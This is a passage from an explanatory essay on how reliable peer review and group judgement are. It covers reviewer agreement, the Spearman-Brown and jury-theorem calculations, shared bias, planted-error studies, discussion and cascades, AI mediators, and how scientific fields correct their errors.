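Agreement among journal reviewers is about as low. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Average agreement was 0.34 on measures based on correlation and 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree.

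Agreement can be high, as *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found among reviewers for a European research funding scheme. But it is hard to say why agreement varies. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined factors such as expertise and experience across 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found mostly small effects.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

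Suppose that two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3, which is a realistic figure. Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, reports that agreement between reviewers who could see the applicants' names ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 in the data from Cole and colleagues' study.

In the textbook model described earlier, a score X is the paper's true quality T plus a random error E. If two reviewers' errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their scores equals the reliability of either one:

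r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

One reviewer's correlation with the true quality is the square root of this:

Cov(X, T) / (SD(X) × SD(T)) = Var(T) / (SD(X) × SD(T)) = SD(T) / SD(X) = √r

If the correlation between two reviewers' scores, r, is 0.3, the correlation between one reviewer's scores and quality is √0.3, or about 0.55. This is higher than r because it is affected by one reviewer's errors rather than two reviewers'. A reviewer can therefore be a better judge than her disagreements with colleagues suggest. But 0.55 is the highest the correlation with quality could be, because the model assumes that reviewers' errors are all random.

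Averaging several reviewers helps because their random errors partly cancel. The average of k independent errors has variance Var(E)/k, and putting this into the formula for r gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the average of k reviewers = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, four reviewers reach 1.2/1.9, or about 0.63.

| Reviewers | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation with quality |
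|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The formula can also estimate a single reviewer's reliability from the correlation between two committees' average scores. The two NeurIPS committees' averages in 2021 correlated at 0.586, from which Huang calculates a reliability of 0.26 for a single reviewer if each committee had four reviewers, or 0.32 if each had three.

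The first few extra reviewers help a lot and later ones help much less, though each takes the same amount of work. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 took 188 working years, and that going from about three reviews per paper to almost four would take roughly 50 more. In their model, this would raise the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance only from 58.5 to 60.8 per cent.

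### When reviewers share a bias

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose instead that they all favour papers from famous laboratories, whatever the quality of the work. Each score is now X = T + B + E, where B is a bias that differs from paper to paper but is the same for every reviewer. If B is unrelated to quality, then

- agreement between two reviewers = (Var(T) + Var(B)) / (Var(T) + Var(B) + Var(E))
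- correlation of one score with quality = √(Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(B) + Var(E)))

A larger Var(B) raises the first number and lowers the second. To continue the example, let Var(T) be 0.3 and Var(E) be 0.7, and add a bias with the same variance as quality.

| | Random error only | With shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two reviewers | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| One reviewer's correlation with quality | 0.55 | 0.48 |
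| Reliability of four reviewers' average | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Four reviewers' correlation with quality | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Someone who saw only the agreement figures would think the biased reviewers were better. Averaging the scores of more such reviewers would cancel their random errors but not their shared bias, so even the average of infinitely many would correlate with quality at only 0.71.

There is some evidence of this kind of bias. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes a controlled experiment at the 2017 WSDM computer science conference. Reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions more than reviewers who read the same papers without the names did.

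In a well-known test from 1982, Peters and Ceci took twelve psychology articles, replaced the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented ones, and resubmitted the articles to the journals that had published them. Nine reached review, and the journals rejected eight of them. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a selective journal might well have rejected most of the nine on a second reading even with the original affiliations.

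In a simpler example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would agree perfectly but judge badly. Cortes and Lawrence add that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes may be preferable, because a paper that one committee rejects by bad luck can still be accepted by another, while a paper that every committee is prejudiced against will be rejected everywhere.

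Agreement can also rise because reviewers adjust their scores towards one another. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviewers of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers talked. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated such score changes without giving the simulated reviewers any new information about the papers. Agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32 per cent fell from 61.3 to 57.7 per cent. This shows that the rise in agreement is no evidence that selection improved, though it doesn't show that the actual process made selection worse, because real reviewers learn from authors' replies. The same caution applies to AI reviewers, as *APRES* (2026) reports that their committees disagree with one another less than human committees do.

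### Errors that researchers planted

Researchers can test validity more directly by putting errors into a paper and counting how many the reviewers find. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. A few reviewers commented on four or five of the errors, more found one or two, and many found none.

Sara Schroter and colleagues reported a larger test in 2008. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, they put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 *BMJ* reviewers, and between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each one. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, according to the study's abstract, which the economist Blattman quotes on his blog.

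Some errors were much easier to spot than others. More than 60 per cent of reviewers noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, so they must have found the other major errors less often. Three reviewers would therefore tend to find the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones. Together they would probably find less than two-thirds of the errors, the proportion expected if each reviewer had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding any given error (1 − 0.7³ = 0.66).

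Short training courses did little to help reviewers find errors. On the second paper, the two groups of trained reviewers found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors on average, compared with 2.13 for untrained ones, but six months later the difference was no longer clear. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

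Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so ordinary reviews are useful evidence too. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split the reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment into separate claims. Only about a third of one committee's claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews. Broad evaluations, such as calling a paper's techniques incremental, overlapped more often (40 per cent) than specific points that someone could check in the paper (31 per cent).

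The reviewers didn't necessarily disagree about the other two-thirds. A reviewer who didn't mention a missing experiment might well have accepted the point if she had seen it. Some of the inconsistency between committees may therefore come from what reviewers notice, rather than how they would weigh the same objections.

Liu and colleagues also used the model to check reviewers' claims about 101 of the papers. It classed 18 per cent of the specific claims as clearly contradicted by the paper. Claims that both committees had made were no more likely to be right than claims that only one had made. But the check had a serious weakness, because it used the final versions of the papers, and authors may have added whatever the reviewers had said was missing. If both committees asked for the same experiment, the authors had more reason to add it, which would make a correct criticism look wrong.

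### Can reviewers at least screen out bad work?

Defenders of peer review can accept most of these results and reply that its main purpose is to stop bad work. On this view, reviewers reliably recognise poor papers but rank the rest more or less at random.

The 2021 NeurIPS figures do not show this, although they seem to at first. The second committee overturned 51 per cent of acceptances but only 15 per cent of rejections. Both figures come from the same 203 disputed papers, which one committee accepted and the other rejected, and the percentages differ only because there were far more rejections overall. Drawing lots would have overturned 77 per cent of acceptances and 23 per cent of rejections, so the committees' rates were both about a third lower than chance.

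The same problem affects a result in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*. Pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application was good enough to fund in 81 to 82 per cent of cases for poor applications and 33 to 35 per cent for top ones. The cut-off was near the top of the scale, so two reviewers could give a poor application very different scores and still agree that it shouldn't be funded. Their scores were further apart on the poor applications.

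In *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment* (Communications of the ACM), the computer scientist Hannah Bast describes a better test, which she ran at the 2018 European Symposium on Algorithms. Two committees of twelve people each reviewed all 51 submissions to one track. Bast counted a paper as a clear reject if at least one reviewer gave it the lowest score and none gave it a positive one. One committee had 20 clear rejects and the other had 17, and neither considered accepting any of the other's clear rejects. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so this would be very unlikely if they had chosen at random.

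The committees agreed much less about the best papers. Nine papers got the top score from every reviewer on one committee. The other committee rejected four of them, and only two got the top score from all its reviewers. This was a medium-sized conference with a fairly close-knit community, so committees at larger conferences probably agree even less. At NeurIPS in 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both, compared with about one expected by chance.

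Citation counts support the same conclusion. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers from 2014. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers (0.05) and a correlation of 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers the pair could trace. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

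The contrast may arise partly because the accepted papers had already passed a cut-off, so their scores varied less, as with the NIH grants. Citations also measure popularity, not just quality. Screening rejected one paper that went on to gather more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

The planted-error studies fit the defence better than they seem to. On Schroter's second test paper, 76 per cent of untrained reviewers recommended rejection, although they found only about two of the nine major errors. A reviewer doesn't need to find every error if one is enough to justify rejection. But these reviewers didn't judge a version without the errors, so we don't know how many would have rejected that too.

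The defence is roughly right about the bottom third or so of papers, but reviewers have difficulty picking out the very best papers as well as judging those in the middle. Some researchers would therefore let reviewers remove the weakest work and leave more of the rest to chance. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* describes a plan to fund the remaining proposals at random, and Bast suggests a lottery in which papers with higher scores have better odds. Such schemes would stop committees from spending time on distinctions they can't make reliably. They wouldn't help a good but unconventional paper that every committee dislikes, because it would never reach the lottery.

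### Predicting which studies will replicate

Experts have done better on the narrower question of whether a published result will appear again when somebody repeats the study. In psychology and economics, teams have repeated many published experiments with new participants. Before the new results were known, the teams surveyed other researchers about how likely each result was to replicate, then let them bet in a prediction market. A typical contract paid a fixed sum if the study replicated, so its price showed roughly how likely traders thought replication was.

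*Predicting replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects covering 103 findings, of which about half replicated. The prediction markets were right 73 per cent of the time. Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, and average survey answers had one of 0.56. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from combining many people's opinions rather than from the betting.

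All these findings had already appeared in journals, so reviewers and editors had accepted many results that other experts could later identify as doubtful. The reviewers weren't necessarily worse judges, since there were usually only a few of them and they had to decide whether a paper was new, important and well argued as well as whether its main result was real.

The forecasters may also have relied on a fairly simple cue. Gordon and colleagues found that the strength of the original statistical evidence, as measured by its p-value, was related to whether a study replicated. A psychologist who doubts a surprising result from a small sample with a borderline p-value can be right more often than not without deep insight. A successful replication also shows only that an effect is real, not that the original explanation for it is correct, so these forecasts provide no evidence about how well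 experts judge explanations.

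## When does discussion correct mistakes, and when does it spread them?

The researchers who predicted replications did well mostly because their opinions were combined, which doesn't require discussion. The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem in 1785 about combining votes, now called the jury theorem. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that judges err independently and that each has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. A majority vote is then more likely to be right than any single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

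Suppose that eleven independent judges are each right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11, which is about 0.75

If judges decide independently and each is right with probability 0.6, a majority of eleven is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each judge is right with probability 0.4, a majority of eleven is right only about 25 per cent of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further.

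A secret ballot stops judges from copying one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent. *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that the votes will still be correlated if the judges have read the same witness report or learned the same concepts. Suppose the shared evidence is helpful in three cases out of four, and each judge is then right with probability 0.7. In the remaining cases it is misleading, and each is right with probability 0.3. Each judge is right 60 per cent of the time overall, and the correlation between two judges' being right is only 0.125. Yet the majority of a very large group will be right only about 75 per cent of the time, whereas Condorcet's theorem predicts that it will almost always be right.

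| Number of judges | Majority right if judges are independent | Majority right if they share evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| Infinitely many | 100% | 75% |

However many judges vote, their majority can't be right more than 75 per cent of the time, because in one case out of four most of them are wrong, as can happen when reviewers share a bias.

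Discussion makes votes more correlated, which is a reason to avoid it. But it can also make each voter more accurate, because she may learn things from the others that she didn't know or hadn't thought of. Whether a group should talk depends on which effect is larger.

### When one person can convince the rest

The best evidence that discussion corrects mistakes comes from logic puzzles. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides might be A, K, 4 and 7. People have to say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

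In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 70 to 80 per cent of people solved the task when they discussed it in small groups. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) puts the usual success rate for people working alone at 10 to 20 per cent. Voting can't explain this improvement, because if five people each have a 20 per cent chance of solving the task, a majority will be right only about 6 per cent of the time. But the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. So it looks as if one person who understood the task could usually convince the others, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins".

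Trouche and colleagues tested whether groups simply follow their most confident member, who is often right. They gave 42 students three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. (Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) Each student then read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident its author had been. Students who were wrong and read an argument for the right answer switched in 18 of 40 cases, while students who were right and read an argument for the wrong answer switched in none of 35.

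A larger online experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of the 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 39 per cent switched after reading one argument for the right answer, and confident people were no less likely to switch. The researchers then changed the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked, and only 1 of 26 people accepted it.

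Groups of students in Switzerland then discussed the puzzle face to face. The share with the right answer rose from 22 per cent before the discussion to 63 per cent afterwards. In all 11 of the analysed groups where somebody had solved it alone, the whole group adopted the right answer, although the most confident member had been wrong in four of them. Three other groups found the right answer although no member had started with it.

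People sometimes follow the more confident person rather than the better argument. In 1997 Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek gave pairs of people easy mathematics problems. In 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Other researchers found that the only person with the right answer may not mention it if she is unsure. Trouche and colleagues think some of these people had guessed correctly on a multiple-choice question, so they had no argument to give.

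In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a correct, counter-intuitive answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) repeated the discussions with 1,958 visitors to science festivals in 11 French cities, who sat in groups of 20 to 208 and could talk only to their immediate neighbours. Correct answers to the puzzle about Linda rose from 12 to 84 per cent.

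Groups do less well if everyone finds the same mistake tempting. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, gave syllogisms to 239 Argentinian students. Groups did better than individuals overall, but not significantly better on the invalid arguments. This may be because nobody objects to a bad argument if everyone likes its conclusion.

### Questions without a demonstrable answer

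The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis distinguish intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from judgemental tasks, which don't. Discussion leads a group to the correct answer only if the members agree on the rules for settling the question, one of them can show that the answer follows from those rules, and the others know enough to recognise that she is right.

Even a logic puzzle can fail to meet these conditions. One of the Swiss groups rejected a student's correct answer about Linda, arguing that "married" and "not married" don't cover every case because someone might be widowed or in a civil union. Trouche and colleagues left this group out of their analysis because its reasoning was defensible. Most conceptual questions have this problem throughout, since people can dispute the premises as well as the logic.

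On judgemental tasks, groups behave more like voters. The blog post *long live the majority* notes that simple majority rule describes the results of many group experiments, except in logic and mathematics. On questions of perception and general knowledge, researchers can reproduce a group's answer by giving more weight to its more confident members.

In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) tested how discussion affects votes on factual questions that people can't settle by reasoning alone. They asked 250 American students to judge whether statements about politics and history were true, such as one about how fast the national debt had grown under Ronald Reagan. The students voted in groups of five, and some groups could chat online for up to three minutes before voting.

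| Share correct | Easy statements | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual votes without chat | 77% | 52% | 33% |
| Individual votes after chat | 81% | 57% | 44% |
| Group decisions without chat | 92% | 52% | 22% |
| Group decisions after chat | 83% | 56% | 44% |

Chat doubled the groups' accuracy on hard statements, where most people started out wrong. On easy statements, it made individual votes slightly more accurate but made the groups less accurate. The jury theorem helps explain how both can happen. If five people vote independently and each is right 81 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 95 per cent of the time. After a chat, members were usually right or wrong together, so the majority was hardly more accurate than one person.

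Mercier and Claidière had more encouraging results when they asked festival visitors to estimate numbers. After discussion, all six groups that estimated the number of lifts in the Empire State Building had a more accurate average. For the number of goals in the 2010 World Cup, individual estimates improved a lot but the groups' averages didn't. People with extreme guesses had moved towards the middle, but their errors had already been cancelling out in the average.

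They also asked how much compensation someone should get for losing a little finger at work, but drew no firm conclusions because the question had no correct answer. Research on conceptual questions in general has the same problem. If people change their minds after discussing ethics, an experimenter can't tell whether they have corrected a mistake or picked up a new one.

### How mistakes spread

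People can be misled just by seeing one another's answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how many murders there had been in Switzerland in 2006. Each student estimated every answer five times and earned money for accuracy. The students were in groups of twelve, and between estimates they saw their group's average, everybody's estimates, or nothing.

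When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged but the group as a whole became little or no more accurate. A simple identity explains why convergence is a problem:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their estimates

Suppose a tower is 200 metres high and two people guess 140 and 280. Their squared errors are 3,600 and 6,400, which average 5,000. Subtracting the variance of their guesses, 4,900, gives the squared error of their average guess of 210, which is 100. If they see each other's guesses and both move to 210, each becomes much more accurate, but their average does not improve.

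As the students' estimates converged, the true answer was more often near the edge of their range or outside it, so an outsider who relied on that range would be misled. The students also became more confident. But they could not explain their estimates to one another, so the experiment shows the danger of sharing answers without reasons rather than the danger of discussion.

An information cascade can occur even if everyone behaves sensibly. In the simplest model that *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) surveys, people choose one after another between two answers. Suppose each person has a private hint that is right with probability 0.6, and sees earlier people's choices but not their hints. If the first two people choose the same answer, the third should copy them even if her own hint disagrees, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, so no later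 hint has any effect.

The first two people are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The group is therefore wrong in 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 31 per cent, of cases, however many people take part. If 101 people with the same hints voted independently, the majority would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time. A researcher who praises a paper mainly because two respected colleagues liked it can start a cascade in the same way, since a third colleague may then count three independent opinions when there are only two.

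Discussion can also make a group more extreme, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie asked residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They talked in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards the Boulder residents were on average more liberal and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative, even in their private answers.

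One cause is that people hear mostly arguments for one side. If five members of a group of six favour a climate treaty, most of the new arguments each member hears will support it. People may also move towards the group's view because they want its approval. Someone who hears several good new reasons for her view should become more confident in it, so becoming more extreme isn't always a mistake. But people in the two cities moved in opposite directions on the same questions, so if those questions have right answers, people in at least one city moved further from them.

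### Structured discussion

The simplest precaution is for people to write down their own judgements before they talk. This preserves a record of disagreement, and if somebody reads out all the answers, the group hears the right one even when the person who wrote it is hesitant to speak. A group can also keep some independence by splitting into smaller groups that don't influence one another. *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Argentina in which 125 separate groups of four estimated quantities in online chats. Averaging the answers of eight groups gave much smaller errors than averaging the initial guesses of 32 individuals.

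What people talk about also matters. The researchers told some groups to share and combine their initial estimates, and others to break the problem into parts. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, a group might compare it to a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high. The groups that broke problems into parts were slightly more accurate. In another experiment, people improved more when they used this method in groups than when they used it alone.

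In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts never meet. They send their estimates and reasons to a coordinator, who circulates a summary without names, and they revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful person to dominate. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of independent estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Against ordinary discussion, Delphi groups were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Rowe and Wright advise including the experts' reasons in the summary, because a coordinator who circulates only the average is more or less repeating the Zurich experiment.

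Groups can also appoint a critic. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations about a business case than groups that simply sought consensus, although people in the consensus groups were happier with the experience. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for their own side, while those who faced someone who really disagreed thought more about both sides. So an assigned critic seems better than none, but not as good as a sincere opponent. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, similarly concludes that discussion helps when people share a goal but disagree.

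In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what the possible results would mean. Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the idea, reported with Angus Deaton in 2010 that everyday happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and reported in 2023 that both had been partly right, because happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people.

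Other collaborations have settled less. In one, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on a set of brain experiments. The results, published in 2025, contradicted some predictions of each theory, but neither camp gave up its theory. We can't tell from individual cases like these how often the method works, and people who agree to work with an opponent may be unusually willing to change their minds. The method also needs a test that both sides accept, and many conceptual disputes lack one. Philosophers could still use part of the method by agreeing on exactly which premise they dispute.

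### AI mediators

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language models can improve discussion. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how it works. Participants write their opinions, and the system drafts many group statements. It predicts how each participant would rank the statements, then uses those rankings as votes in a simulated election to pick one. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

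*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part in the study and rated the AI's statements as clearer, fairer and more informative than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements, which included dissenting views.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that such rankings can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or merely found the wording acceptable. That seems right. A vague statement can please everyone because each person reads her own view into it. The Habermas Machine may be useful for writing compromises, but people's approval of a compromise is no evidence that they have corrected any mistakes.

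A task with a known answer is a better test for this purpose. One common design, the hidden-profile task, gives each member of a group only part of the relevant information. Such tasks are difficult because people tend to talk about what everybody already knows. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), for example, groups of five chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event, and some groups had a language model as facilitator. The model had no information about the cities, so it could help only by organising the discussion.

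*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that an AI facilitator can make groups more accurate. With a facilitator, 52 of 92 groups (57 per cent) made the correct decision, compared with 15 of 46 (33 per cent) without one. This is much better evidence that mistakes were corrected than a preference for the AI's wording would be, although more than four in ten groups with a facilitator still made the wrong decision.

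### What a discussion needs to correct mistakes

People should form their own judgements before they hear anyone else's, because otherwise a cascade can begin before they discuss anything. They should then exchange reasons instead of votes, so that listeners have something to check. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, someone who hears an argument that the ball costs 5 cents can work out the sum for herself. The group also needs real disagreement, because an hour's discussion among people who share an intuition may only make them more confident in it. Inviting one person who rejects the intuition would probably help more than inviting ten who share it.

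For conceptual questions, the hardest requirement to meet is that people can recognise a good point when they hear it. People are probably better at spotting a flaw than at weighing objections against one another. If so, discussion should be better at correcting mistakes in particular arguments than at producing the right overall verdict. The experiments suggest this but haven't tested it directly. A group could first discuss the points that somebody can demonstrate, and then have its members write down their overall verdicts separately. If they still disagree, the spread of their verdicts is more informative than a compromise.

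## How can a field be more reliable than its members?

A scientific field can arrive at the right answer even if many of its members judge the evidence badly along the way, because it has decades, members who disagree without ever meeting, and the chance to run new experiments. People who discuss a question for an hour can draw only on what the group already knows. Philosophers have explained the field's advantage in several ways, differing mainly over how a field finds and removes its errors.

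### Questioning shared assumptions

The philosopher Helen Longino points out that data support a theory only if one makes further assumptions. Scientists easily overlook an assumption that all their colleagues share. For example, Elisabeth Lloyd found that almost every evolutionary account of the female orgasm took for granted that it was an adaptation, a trait evolution favoured because it was useful. More data wouldn't have exposed this assumption, because researchers would have interpreted the new data in the same way. But someone who didn't share the assumption could have asked what evidence there was for it.

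Longino therefore thinks that objectivity depends on how a community treats its critics. Her own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), lists four conditions:

- There are venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- Criticism has uptake, meaning that the community's beliefs change over time in response to it.
- The standards for judging arguments are public, so critics can appeal to them.
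- Intellectual authority is equal but "tempered". Anybody's view deserves a hearing at first, but people can lose their standing by ignoring objections.

A field gets rid of an error when a critic questions the assumption behind it, defenders of the assumption can't justify it by the shared standards, and other members stop relying on it. Members can fail to take up criticism even where venues for it exist. The geneticist Barbara McClintock proposed that some genes can move within the genome, and later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Evelyn Keller has argued that the values McClintock's colleagues shared made the idea seem implausible to them from the start.

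Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that objectivity in Longino's sense is only agreement on standards that depend on the community's context. A society of astrologers could hold conferences, answer one another's objections and still be wrong. Longino could reply that astrologers would also have to answer astronomers' objections. But the two groups use different standards, and her conditions don't determine whose standards to use. Open criticism is good at revealing assumptions, but a field usually needs more than criticism to find out whether they are true.

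### Dividing the work

Critics also need an alternative, so somebody has to spend years on ideas that most of the field thinks are wrong. Philip Kitcher asked why a sensible scientist would do that. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a vaccine. Method A has a 60 per cent chance of working, method B has an independent 30 per cent chance, and one laboratory is enough to find out whether a method works. If all ten choose A, the field has a 60 per cent chance of success. If one switches to B, the chance rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72 per cent.

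The switch can also benefit the laboratory that makes it, if it wants credit for the discovery. Its chance of being first is 6 per cent on A (a tenth of 60 per cent) but at least 12 per cent on B. The 12 per cent is the chance that B works and A fails (0.3 × 0.4), in which case nobody else can claim the credit. Kitcher concluded that ambition can help a field pursue several options, so that the right theory still has supporters when the popular one runs into problems. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg object that real scientists know too little about what everyone else is doing to calculate their chances this way.

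A field's reliability may also depend on how its scientists communicate. In Kevin Zollman's mathematical models, a field in which everyone hears every result at once can settle on the wrong theory, because a run of misleading early results persuades everybody to abandon the right one and nobody is left to test it. If each scientist talks to only two neighbours, the field takes longer to agree but is more likely to be right. Zollman's example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which doctors abandoned too early in favour of the theory that stomach acid causes them. They took the bacterial theory seriously again only after a new staining method had made the bacteria visible. Other researchers found that the benefit of limiting communication nearly vanishes in models with more scientists or a bigger difference between the theories, so the danger of sharing every result at once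 is probably greatest in small fields where the competing theories are hard to tell apart.

### Arguing by experiment

A field that keeps alternative hypotheses alive also needs a way to decide between them. Strevens, in *The Iron Rule of Explanation*, argues that modern science owes its success to one rule, that scientists must settle their disputes by empirical tests. A test needs a possible outcome that one hypothesis can explain and the other can't. The rule lets scientists go on disagreeing about what a result means, as long as they agree on how to continue the argument.

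Strevens imagines two physicists in about 1830, one who thinks heat is a fluid and another who thinks it is the motion of tiny particles. The sun's heat reaches the earth through empty space, which contains no particles to move, so the second physicist suggests that it travels as rays, like light. They decide to time how long heat takes to cross a vacuum with a pane of glass in the way. The glass should delay a fluid but barely slow rays. Each attempt to save a theory then leads to another measurement. If the glass makes no difference, the first physicist can reply that the fluid slips through invisible holes in it, but the two of them can test that by adding more panes.

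Strevens says in *Baconian Convergence* that science deals with bad data mostly by collecting much more good data. When astronomers photographed an eclipse to test Einstein's theory of gravity, the pictures from one telescope in Brazil wrongly favoured Newton's. Physicists could be sure that this equipment was faulty only once they had accepted Einstein's theory, so discovering the fault can't have convinced them. They changed their minds because a great many later measurements fitted Einstein's theory better.

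Strevens stresses in *The Knowledge Machine* that the rule forbids any other form of persuasion, however well founded. He thinks this strictness is useful because the decisive evidence often lies in tiny details, which people would hardly bother to measure if they had an easier way to win. For example, Andrew Schally had to process brain tissue from 160,000 pigs to get less than a thousandth of a gram of one hormone. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Knowledge Machine by Michael Strevens*, the rule applies only to public statements, so a physicist may still work on a theory because she finds it beautiful.

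*Strevens on scientific explanation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that formal proof also identifies truths reliably, without experiments. It suggests that science might work almost as well if it rewarded any compelling evidence. Strevens can reply that scientists would then do fewer tedious experiments, but this prediction is hard to confirm or refute. The point about proof is clearly right, and mathematics corrects its errors without following his rule.

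### How mathematicians came to trust a proof

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. At one step Kempe had swapped colours along two chains of regions at once, and Heawood produced a map in which the two swaps interfered. The theorem is true, but nobody proved it until 1976.

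*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) uses Kempe's case to argue that a written proof is only one step towards confidence in a theorem. A mathematician first explains her idea to colleagues. If they find it plausible, she circulates a draft, and then referees and a wider audience read it. People who believe the result restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. A false theorem that gets past the referees may still lead to a contradiction when somebody uses it. The paper concludes that other mathematicians, not formal logic, had corrected mathematicians' errors.

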